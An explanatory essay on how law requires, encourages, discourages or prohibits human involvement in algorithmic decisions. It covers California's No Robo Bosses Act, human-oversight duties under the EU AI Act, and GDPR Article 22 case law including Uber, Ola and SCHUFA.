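# Human-in-the-loop requirements in law: how legal rules keep people in algorithmic decisions or push them out

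## What a human in the loop is, and the four ways law affects whether there is one

A human in the loop is a person who takes part in an individual algorithmic decision before it takes effect. The decision may concern a prison sentence, a diagnosis, a claim for unemployment benefit or a military target. An algorithm supplies a score, a recommendation or a finished result, and the person responds to it. Governments have begun to require such a person by law. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, cite a compilation by the researcher Ben Green of more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government decisions. They add that a good deal of older law, including traffic and medical malpractice law, already affects whether a person stays in such decisions, often unintentionally.

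Suppose a warehouse's software turns scanner records into a weekly productivity score for each worker, and recommends dismissing one whose score falls into the bottom group. Tools of this general kind are common. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026), 90% of the American managers in an OECD survey reported having at least one, compared with 79% across Europe and 40% in Japan. Whether a supervisor looks at the worker's case before the dismissal depends partly on cost and habit, and partly on law. Crootof, Kaminski and Price sort the legal influences into four kinds, in which law requires, encourages, discourages or prohibits a person's part in the decision.

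### Requiring, encouraging, discouraging, prohibiting

California deliberately requires a human in some employment decisions. The No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and forbids employers to rely "solely" on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that "primarily relies" on such a system must also direct a person to corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files and supervisors' evaluations (National Law Review, *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, 2026). If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, the employer may not use it. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives an example in which software reads an employee's timecards and reports chronic absenteeism. The reviewer finds in the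 employee's file that the absences were protected leave, so the employer cannot dismiss the employee based on the report. Other laws may require a human by accident. Two international conventions on road traffic require every moving vehicle to have a driver, which may amount to a de facto mandate, a rule that in effect requires a human although nobody wrote it with algorithms in mind.

A law can also let employers automate dismissals but require notices, explanations or audits when they do. An employer then has a reason to involve a supervisor, because doing so frees the process from those requirements. Lawyers call this regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a process so that it falls under a lighter rule. The California Act creates some of this incentive alongside its requirement. Its notice and corroboration duties apply only where the employer "primarily relies" on the software.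 The Act does not define that phrase, so it helps an employer to record enough of a supervisor's own judgement to argue that it did not rely primarily on the software. Crootof and colleagues identify two other ways law encourages human involvement. Where courts tend to blame the person closest to an accident, the maker of a system benefits from having a person there. And an American public body has a reason to use a human decision-maker because acting on a score alone leaves it more open to the kind of due process claim that Houston's teachers brought over a secret formula for rating their work.

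The law can discourage human involvement without any rule against it. Where the law is silent, human supervisors tend to drop out because their review takes time and wages, while software costs almost nothing per case. Stock trading is the extreme example, since algorithms act in millionths of a second and requiring a person to approve each trade would destroy that advantage. Directors' duties to shareholders add some legal pressure in the same direction. Other rules make human involvement itself a legal liability. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept human involvement in its surveillance material to a minimum, on the theory that processing by machine alone was not a "search" under the Fourth Amendment.

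Finally, a legislature that distrusted supervisors because of favouritism or prejudice could require employers to follow the score and forbid anyone to change it. In 2023 Crootof and colleagues knew of no law that banned a human from the loop, though they noted that the legal scholar Orly Lobel had proposed such bans where human involvement would add error and bias. The closest precedents they found were mandatory sentencing laws and workers' compensation tables that fix a sum for each injury, both of which restrict discretion without any software.

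A single body of law can have more than one of these four effects. Liability law is the clearest example. It encourages keeping a human involved as long as courts look for a person to blame. It would discourage this if courts came to treat following the software as the standard of care, the conduct they expect of a reasonable professional, because a doctor who overrode the software and turned out to be wrong would then have no defence.

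### In, on and out of the loop

A human in the loop takes part in deciding the individual case, like the supervisor who reads the score and decides whether to dismiss, the doctor who chooses whether to consult a diagnostic program, or the commander who declines to attack a target that software has recommended. A human on the loop monitors a running system and can step in, but does not decide each case. A human is out of the loop, or "off" it in some writing, when the system decides and acts without anyone taking part in the case, as when a firm's software rejects job applicants and no one ever looks at the rejections.

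In practice, the categories "in the loop" and "on the loop" overlap. Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can change, approve or immediately implement an individual decision as in the loop, including many people whom others would place on it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a sharper test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the process stops, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the process finishes but the person could have prevented or altered the result, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. In the warehouse, a supervisor is a gate if a dismissal letter waits until they click "approve", and a switch if the letter goes out after 48 hours unless they cancel it. The employer could move from one arrangement to the other by changing a default setting, and the supervisor's screen might look almost the same afterwards.

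Baum and Laux also describe a manager as on the loop if the manager reviews each month's dismissals afterward or sets limits on the software in advance. Such a manager can improve later decisions, but the review comes too late to stop dismissals the software has already made.

Neither of these accounts requires the person to be any good at the task. Crootof and colleagues left that requirement out deliberately, so that they could examine laws that put people into decisions without giving them the means to affect the outcome. Other scholars, including Crootof and Kaminski in earlier work, speak of a human in the loop only when the person has some degree of meaningful influence, and European data protection guidance disregards human involvement that is only a "token gesture". If a supervisor approves every recommendation unread, the looser definition still counts the supervisor as a human in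 the loop, but the stricter one treats the worker's dismissal as a solely automated decision, with whatever legal protection that brings.

### Where the loop begins and ends

Crootof and colleagues concede that their own definition is misleading, because people are involved throughout automated systems. Engineers choose the training data and set the thresholds, managers buy the product and decide what to do with its output, and inspectors examine the failures. Whether there is a human in the loop therefore depends on which of these activities count as part of the loop.

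Their example is an elevator, where the same machine may or may not have a human in the loop depending on how its task is defined. If the task is to carry a car to whichever floor someone has requested, nobody is in the loop, because operators no longer work the controls. If the task includes deciding to call the elevator and choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop and does most of the thinking.

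The warehouse example is ambiguous in the same way. Nobody is in the loop if it covers only the calculation of the score, but the supervisor is if it covers the final step. A wider loop also includes the operations manager who set the hourly quota and the vendor's engineer who decided whether a broken scanner counts as idle time, and either of them may have had more to do with the dismissal than the supervisor did. A law that addresses only the final step does not regulate them. Crootof and colleagues see the same problem in the debate on autonomous weapons, where the International Committee of the Red Cross has concentrated on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. That focus leaves out the people who build and train software that only recommends targets, although their work can be just as lethal.

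If every engineer and purchasing manager is in the loop, however, the phrase no longer helps a legislator decide whose approval a dismissal needs. Crootof and colleagues accept that a narrow focus is sometimes useful, but they object that lawmakers usually adopt it without noticing. The gate-and-switch test doesn't settle who is in the loop either, as Baum and Laux acknowledge, because the answer depends on which process is being considered. Their example is a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. The driver is a gate for the lane changes and a switch for the route. During the braking the driver is neither, though a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand still has some influence. It therefore makes sense to name the process first and then ask whether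 it can finish without the person.

### Being present without checking

A person can be in the loop and still make no difference because of automation bias or rubber-stamping. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output too readily, even against other evidence. Rubber-stamping is approving a system's output without examining it. A supervisor with automation bias may read the worker's file, see that the scanner kept failing in the weeks when the score dropped, and trust the score anyway. A supervisor who rubber-stamps never opens the file, perhaps because two hundred others are waiting. More time might stop the rubber-stamping but do little about the automation bias. On Baum and Laux's test, the rubber-stamping supervisor is still a gate, and so still in the loop, but is not overseeing anything.

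California's duty to corroborate is meant to prevent this sort of empty approval by making the reviewer compare the output with something. Its weakness is that the reviewer can choose what to compare it with. A reviewer who rechecks the data behind the score may catch a miscalculation, but will probably not learn about the faulty scanner, or about the protected leave in the timecard case. For that, the reviewer needs the personnel file or a conversation with the worker, which the Act allows but does not require.

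### Nine things the person may be there to do

Lawmakers often add a person to an algorithmic decision because they believe human and machine will make up for each other's weaknesses. Crootof and colleagues call this assumption the "MABA-MABA trap" (from "men are better at" and "machines are better at"). Lawmakers rarely say what they expect the person to do. Crootof and colleagues give nine possible roles as examples, and one person may fill several at once.

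| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, or fit the result to the individual | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes transfusions for a patient who refuses blood on religious grounds |
| Resilience | Take over, or shut the system down, when it fails | A pilot flies the plane after the autopilot puts it into a dive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | A judge explains the length of a sentence to the defendant |
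| Dignitary | Spare people the indignity of a machine's judgement | A manager, rather than a program, decides whether someone loses a job |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | A physician answers for a diagnosis that software suggested |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | An official signs each output so that the agency can point to a signature |
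| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader must approve each high-speed trade |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | A driver stays aboard a truck that can drive itself |
| Interface | Connect the system to the people who use it | A tax adviser enters a client's details and explains the result |

Most people have the corrective role in mind when they think of a human in the loop, and error rates from Michigan's unemployment agency illustrate it. The agency's MIDAS system accused claimants of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and began to garnish wages and tax refunds when they did not reply, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer had taken part. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap is not an exact measure of the reviewers'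 effect, and a 44% error rate is still very bad. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud.

The dignitary role is more contested. In its strong form, the argument is that a machine's decision about something important reduces a person to data, and that a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called that view "neo-Luddite". In a weaker form, which Crootof and colleagues find easier to accept, the human matters because they give the affected person a hearing or take circumstances into account. On that version, a supervisor who never speaks to the worker does not protect the worker's dignity.

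Each role calls for different powers. A person meant to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone meant to justify the result needs to understand how the system reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. A person can absorb blame without having any power, as a "liability sponge", a phrase Crootof and colleagues borrow from M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang. So the same rule can succeed in one role and fail in another. A supervisor who accurately explains the score to the warehouse worker but confirms a mistaken dismissal has fulfilled the justifying role and failed in the corrective one. Similarly, a rule that keeps doctors in a process may save their jobs but injure more patients.

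The California Act shows how easily the purposes mix. In a statement quoted by ITPro, its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, said that "no worker should ever be fired or disciplined by a robo boss", which reads as an argument from dignity. In the same statement he objected to AI's errors and bias, which is a corrective argument. Accurate software might one day meet the second objection but not the first, so an assessment of the Act would have to say which it was judging. Self-interest can also be mixed in. Professions with jobs to protect tend to argue that their members catch mistakes, and that argument can hide the obvious alternative of demanding better software. Crootof and colleagues want legislators to state the human's intended role or require designers to state it, though they doubt that many designers will admit to wanting the human as a liability sponge.

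## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight that aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (Article 14). This is the corrective role in Crootof and colleagues' list. The duty applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign people to do so.

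Software that ranks job applicants is a useful test case because a person usually still makes the final choice. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tools work. The software extracts facts from each CV (parsing) and turns the CV and the job description into lists of numbers it can compare. It then scores each applicant on how well the two match, ranks everyone, and sends recruiters a shortlist.

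### Which systems are high-risk

The rule on the European Commission's *Article 6* page has two branches. One covers AI that is a product already regulated by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed this branch, so AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component.

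The other branch covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses named in the annex count, and they include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The ranking tool is therefore high-risk unless an exemption applies.

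According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether a system falls under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, because it cannot change what the system is for. A European employer therefore cannot avoid the high-risk classification by having a supervisor sign off the software's ranking, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. Under California's No Robo Bosses Act, by contrast, the employer's duties depend on how far it relies on the software.

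Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on the purpose the provider gives it in its instructions, contracts and advertising. The European Commission warns that a provider cannot exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its sales material. An employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking CVs may become the provider of that tool, and would then have to meet a provider's design duties as well as a deployer's duties.

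### Five things the overseer must be able to do

*Article 14*, as shown on the European Commission's page with the 2026 amendment, requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The provider builds some safeguards into the system, where technically feasible, and specifies others for the deployer to implement. These safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the provider must give the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate".

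The overseer must first be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation to notice anomalies and unexpected performance. Parsing is a likely source of trouble in the ranking tool, because CVs vary so much in layout and phrasing. A recruiter who doesn't know that the parser has trouble with two-column CVs will see only a low score and won't know to go back and check those applicants. Monitoring also requires comparing many applicants. If a software update halves the scores of everyone who trained abroad, a recruiter reading one CV at a time will probably miss it.

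Vendors may not know these limits themselves, in which case they can hardly explain them to recruiters. Many build their tools on another company's large language model. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with the compliance and development teams of an Italian bank, argue that this leaves gaps in what the vendor can document. The vendor is legally responsible for the finished tool, but the model's maker holds much of the relevant information and can update the model without the vendor's control. The Act obliges makers of such models to share information, and a recital calls for vendors to have a "good understanding" of the model. Punzi and colleagues note that the voluntary contract terms the EU's AI Office is supposed to recommend for these relationships have not appeared.

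Next, the overseer must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The Act singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as the ranking tool does. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning on the screen, but it could do more by having recruiters record their own view of a CV before the score appears. The wording covers only awareness, though, and a recruiter who knows that people defer to scores can still defer to the tool's.

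The overseer must also be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. Suppose the tool scores an applicant 82 out of 100 for how closely the CV resembles the job description. That does not mean the applicant has an 82% chance of doing the job well, and the gap between 82 and 79 may mean nothing. The provider could help by showing which parts of the CV raised or lowered the score. This is harder when a language model produces the score directly, as in some tools, because there is no simple formula.

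The fourth ability is to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A recruiter could set the ranking aside for an unusual post, interview the person in 212th place, or withdraw a rejection already sent. These options depend on what the recruiter can see. If the screen shows only the top twenty names, an "override" button would not be enough, because the recruiter could reorder those twenty but could not select anyone else.

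Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. For a ranking tool that emails rejections overnight, a safe state would presumably mean that the remaining applications wait for a person to review them, without being rejected or lost.

### What the employer must do, and what changed from the 2021 draft

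A well-designed ranking tool achieves little if the person overseeing it cannot use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This rules out a junior assistant who has had no training or is not allowed to depart from the shortlist.

The Commission's 2021 proposal addressed the overseer's competence only in Recital 48, in the preamble. Recitals guide interpretation but do not impose duties of their own, so an employer could have argued that it had no specific duty to its overseers. Article 26(2) of the final Act requires deployers to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The 2026 amendment kept this requirement but softened a more general duty on AI literacy. Companies must now take measures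 to help their staff develop a sufficient understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that they reach it.

Article 26 does not specify how much time a human overseer must have. An employer could give a competent, trained and authorised recruiter four hundred CVs to review in one afternoon and argue that it had complied. A regulator might answer that "necessary support" includes a manageable workload, which seems the better reading, but Article 26(3) also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. Neither the Act nor the Commission's draft guidelines on classification sets a maximum caseload.

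The deployer's remaining duties support the overseer's work. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the tool as instructed creates a risk of the kind the Act covers, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also tell applicants that they are subject to the system, which gives rejected applicants at least a reason to ask questions.

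### An ability to override, without a human decision in each case

None of this requires the recruiter to decide every application personally. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 calls for a switch, meaning someone able to step in, while Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is more naturally read as calling for a gate. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor the system and intervene. On this reading, the tool could automatically reject the bottom half of the applicants without breaching Article 14, as long as a capable person was watching and could step in. Doing so might still breach Article 22.

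The wording of Article 14 supports them. It refers to automation bias "in particular" where people take the decisions, which implies that the duty also covers systems that act on their own. Annex III includes AI that helps to run gas and electricity supplies, where waiting for approval of every adjustment could be dangerous. Baum and Laux also argue that a well-prepared monitor can protect people better than a gate who rubber-stamps decisions. The drawback is for the individual applicant, because a monitor may notice that the tool treats a whole group badly and still never look at the one CV that it misread.

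An overseer's ability to catch mistakes is also harder to check than a signature. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that a regulator can see whether a company assigned and trained someone, but can hardly see whether that person could spot an error. Bauer adds that this ability decays when the system is good, presumably because the overseer rarely has to use it. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and the paper is mostly a theoretical model, but the point about evidence seems right. Logs could help a little. If recruiters changed none of five thousand rankings, an inspector would have reason to ask why, though the record would look the same whether the tool was excellent or the team was careless.

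In many companies, the recruiter who picks from the shortlist will also be assigned to oversee the tool. Baum and Laux see a conflict here, because someone who is part of the process has less distance from it. They suggest adding a second person to review overall patterns, and a design that shows where the recruiter and an independent benchmark disagree. The Act allows both measures but does not require them.

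### The two-person check on biometric identification

Article 14(5) requires case-by-case human approval for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate verification matters because a second reviewer who sees that the first has already agreed is a weaker check.

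The two-person rule has a broad exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so a government can remove the check where a mistake would do the most damage. The reason for the exception is presumably urgency, as a border post at night may not have two trained reviewers.

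Some protection remains when police use the technology on recorded material. Under Article 26(10), they may not make a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position based solely on the system's output. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they also need authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding. They don't need authorisation when they are first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence.

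### The exemption for tools that only assist

Article 6(3) lets a provider take an Annex III system out of the high-risk class if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider must show that the system meets one of four conditions.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Probably exempt | Probably not exempt |
|---|---|---|
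| Narrow procedural task | Sorting applications by the grade applied for, or marking duplicates | Scoring or ranking them, or labelling documents "useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Showing officials where a completed benefits check departs from earlier ones | Replacing the official's assessment without proper human review |
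| Preparing for an assessment | Supplying the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the particular case |

The examples follow the European Commission's draft guidelines, which interpret all four conditions narrowly. Only the condition on past decisions mentions human review. The Commission would require that review to be meaningful and comprehensive, with the reviewer re-examining the material behind the first decision. It would also require the system to explain any discrepancy it flags.

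A provider can't use the exemption if its system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as performance at work or reliability. The ranking tool therefore doesn't qualify, both because ranking is more than a procedural task and because scoring a candidate is profiling. The Commission also gives the example of software that checks whether recruiters depart from the company's usual hiring pattern. This software might meet the condition on past decisions, but it remains high-risk if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because it is then profiling the recruiters.

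The exemption gives providers an incentive to describe their software as mere preparation for a human decision, because those that succeed avoid all the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. The case for exempting a tool is that a person does the real assessment, yet the employer that uses it has no duty under Article 26 to give that person training, authority or support. On these tests alone, a tool that writes a one-paragraph summary of each CV is hard to place. Its vendor could call the summary a general input, but a summary that leaves out an applicant's best qualification may decide the outcome before the recruiter opens the file.

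The Commission's draft limits this arbitrage. A provider cannot earn the exemption simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. The human's role counts only as evidence that the software's own task is narrow, preparatory or confined to improving finished work. The incentive also has some benefit, since it rewards vendors for building modest tools that organise files and leave judgement to people. The weak point is that providers assess themselves, and no authority has to agree before the product goes on sale. Providers must document their reasoning, show it to the authorities on request and register the system. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026) described the documentation and the public database entry as still necessary after the July amendment.

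### Later dates, unfinished guidance

The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products, but the Digital Omnibus moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's reasons included the late preparation of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the core requirements as unchanged. Older systems may be exempt for longer. When the European Commission wrote its draft guidelines, the Act covered a system already on the market before the original start date only if its design later changed significantly, though systems intended for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 regardless.

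The Commission's guidelines are late. Article 6 gave it until 2 February 2026 to publish them, but the draft did not appear until 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines will not bind courts, and they cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements, including oversight. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written its own guide to Article 14.

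Providers will probably rely more on a European standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes harmonised standards as technical specifications that help providers demonstrate compliance with the law. The quality management standard took effect for this purpose on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The human oversight standard is still a draft. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published it in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and opened it to comment until 7 October. Public comments might not change the first edition, because an exceptional measure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows the two European standards bodies to skip the final vote after a positive consultation and leave the comments for the next version.

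The draft's table of contents suggests more practical detail than Article 14 provides. It groups oversight measures into review after the event, intervention when an alert sounds, and continuous monitoring. Separate sections cover how quickly a person must react, overload, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. Another covers testing for automation bias, which could give regulators some of the evidence that Bauer finds missing. For biometric systems, the contents list technical means of blocking matches that nobody has reviewed and of keeping reviewers independent of each other.

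### AI agents that take many steps

An AI agent carries out a task through a chain of actions. A recruitment agent might read CVs, search the web for each applicant's past work, score the results and send the rejections. The European Commission would classify the whole chain as one system. If the actions together serve a high-risk purpose, the whole agent would be high-risk, even if one step, such as converting CVs into a standard format, would be exempt on its own. A vendor therefore could not avoid Article 14 by splitting a ranking tool into small procedural modules.

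That settles whether someone must oversee the agent, but not how. Article 14 has no special rule for agents, and no heading in the draft standard mentions them. If the agent confuses an applicant with a namesake who has a criminal record, the recruiter may see only a low score at the end of fifty steps, and can override it without learning what went wrong. Baum and Laux suggest that agents may act too fast, too opaquely and on too large a scale for people to watch and correct them, and that setting limits in advance may still work where live supervision does not.

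Limits alone would probably not satisfy Article 14, because the overseer must be able to override the output in any particular situation and stop the system while it is running. An employer could combine limits with human review by letting the agent search and score on its own but requiring a recruiter to approve each rejection before it is sent. The recruiter would need to see which web pages the agent used to reliably notice when one was about someone else with the same name.

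## The right not to be subject to a solely automated decision in the EU and the UK

An employer that has a recruiter approve each rejection may be doing so because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The article gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions that software makes alone. It concerns the individual applicant whom the software rejected and applies whether or not the software is high-risk, whereas the AI Act's oversight duty concerns a high-risk system as a whole.

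### When Article 22 applies

The article applies to a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal effect on that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract or refusing housing benefit has a legal effect. As examples of similarly significant effects, the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment "without any human intervention". The article therefore covers a tool that ranks job applicants and emails rejections without human review, but not film recommendations or most advertising.

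The EU's data protection authorities, in guidelines finalised in 2018, and the EU's Court of Justice, in a 2023 ruling, both treat Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that binds an organisation whether or not anyone complains. If people had to claim the right before it applied, as they usually do with rights, an employer could automate every rejection until somebody objected. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a policy paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, likewise describes the present law as a general ban with listed exceptions.

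### The exceptions, and the human who comes afterwards

An organisation may decide by software alone if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The contract exception matters most to business, and the argument about it is over what counts as "necessary". The 2018 guidelines interpret the word strictly, so automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would also be effective. They accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones, but an employer with sixty applications could hardly argue this. Consent is little help to employers, because an applicant who fears losing the chance of a job is not choosing freely.

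German tax law allows tax offices to issue assessments entirely by software unless there is a reason for an official to look at the case. A taxpayer can supply that reason by writing in a particular field of the tax return.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must offer safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A statute that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards of its own. Under any of the exceptions, the organisation may use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

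These safeguards involve a human only after the software has made a decision, and only if the person affected asks. Under the guidelines, this reviewer should reassess all the relevant data, including anything new the person has sent in, and have the authority and capability to change the result.

Article 22 therefore restricts full automation, but it also gives companies an incentive to add a human, because the rule no longer applies once a decision is not "solely" automated. Suppose a company uses software to reject 5,000 applicants a year, and one in a hundred asks for a review. If the company relies on an exception, a recruiter must reconsider 50 cases. If it wants to stay outside Article 22, a recruiter must take part in all 5,000. That is a lot of work if taking part means reading each CV, but very little if it means clicking "approve". In that case, applicants would have neither a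 real review before the decision nor a right to one afterwards.

### How much involvement is enough

On the most literal reading, the rule does not cover a decision that a person has approved with a click, because that decision is not based "solely" on automated processing. The drafting history gives this reading some support, since the European Parliament wanted the rule to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and the final text leaves out "predominantly". Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar view under the older law in 2014, when it held that a credit score was not an automated decision if it merely served as the basis for a person's final decision.

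The 2018 guidelines reject the literal reading. An organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and an employee who routinely applies the software's results without influencing them does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who sees only the score does not meet the last condition, however senior they are. The guidelines also tell organisations to record how far people are involved, and at what stage, in their data protection impact assessment.

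The guidelines do not bind courts, but their reading is better because otherwise an organisation could avoid Article 22 by having someone click a button to approve each automated decision. The removal of the word "predominantly" suggests that Article 22 does not cover decisions by a competent recruiter who studies the file and gives the score a lot of weight. It does not support exempting an employer whose recruiter has no influence on the outcome.

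The guidelines give little help with cases that fall between those two recruiters. They set no minimum time per case and no expected rate of disagreement. A reviewer who has full authority and the whole file, but always agrees with the software because of automation bias, would probably satisfy them.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a demanding version of the test in April 2023. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in the UK and Portugal whom it accused of fraud. It argued that specialist staff had investigated and decided each case, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed because Uber had not shown the staff's qualifications or knowledge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers. It concluded that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

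On the same day, the court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, which profiled its drivers automatically, including by giving them a fraud probability score. The court held that Article 22 also covered this profiling and that Ola had to give drivers information about it.

The Uber ruling puts the burden of proof on the company. Uber could name the team that took the decisions, but it could not prove what the team contributed. This helps workers, who cannot see how the decisions are made, although a company with similar staff but better records of its reviews might win. The court also considered whether anyone had spoken to the drivers, which goes beyond the guidelines. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should consider the data but need not speak to the person affected.

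### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

In the drivers' cases, the same company produced the result and acted on it. In credit, one firm often calculates the score and another uses it to decide whether to lend. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay and sells the estimates to banks and shops. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

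That left her with nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA had the explanation but denied having decided anything, while the bank had made the decision but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21, by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led a bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

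The ruling makes a nominal human much less useful for avoiding Article 22. A bank clerk who signs the refusal does not take the score outside the article, because the decision happened at SCHUFA, where no person was involved. The clerk would have to give the score so little weight that the bank no longer drew on it strongly. The Court did not say how little that is, or how to treat a bank whose clerks study some files carefully and sign the rest with little scrutiny.

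SCHUFA then needed its own exception, and none fits well. It has no contract with most of the people it scores, and the Court seriously doubted that the German provision on credit scoring was compatible with EU law.

Two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning outside credit. Austria's employment service had developed software that predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work, while its advisers formally decided what support each person received. The court set aside a ruling in the service's favour and sent the case back so that the lower court could examine how far the advisers' decisions depended on the prediction.

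A similar argument could apply to the vendor of a CV-ranking tool if employers draw strongly on its scores. But if the vendor only processes data on the employer's instructions, a court would more likely attribute the decision to the employer.

### What the person can find out

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know how it was made. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in February 2025 in case C-203/22, which concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the agency's automated assessment found her not creditworthy. Article 15 of the GDPR allows people subject to such decisions to demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

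The Court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The agency might comply by telling her how much a change in her data, such as a higher income, would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the need for secrecy against her right to know.

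This duty depends on the same trigger. An organisation whose decisions fall outside Article 22 must still give people access to their data, but it has a much stronger argument that it doesn't have to explain the logic behind those decisions. This gives it another reason to put a person in the loop, or to claim that it has.

### Chains with several steps

Writing before the SCHUFA judgment, Binns and Veale (2021) argue in *Is That Your Final Decision?* that Article 22 suits a single decision made at one moment, while real systems combine automated and human steps in a chain. Checking only whether a person took part in the last step misses what happened earlier. They describe five complications, all of which a recruitment process can illustrate.

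A company may automate decisions for only some people. For example, its hiring software might reject the bottom half of applicants and accept the top tenth, while a recruiter reads the rest. The company can truthfully say that humans take part in its hiring, but most applicants have had a solely automated decision. It may also be unclear which step in the chain is the decision, which was the issue in SCHUFA, and whether a step counts as significant because it could harm someone or only when it does. The same filter can end one applicant's chances and do no harm to another whom it lets through.

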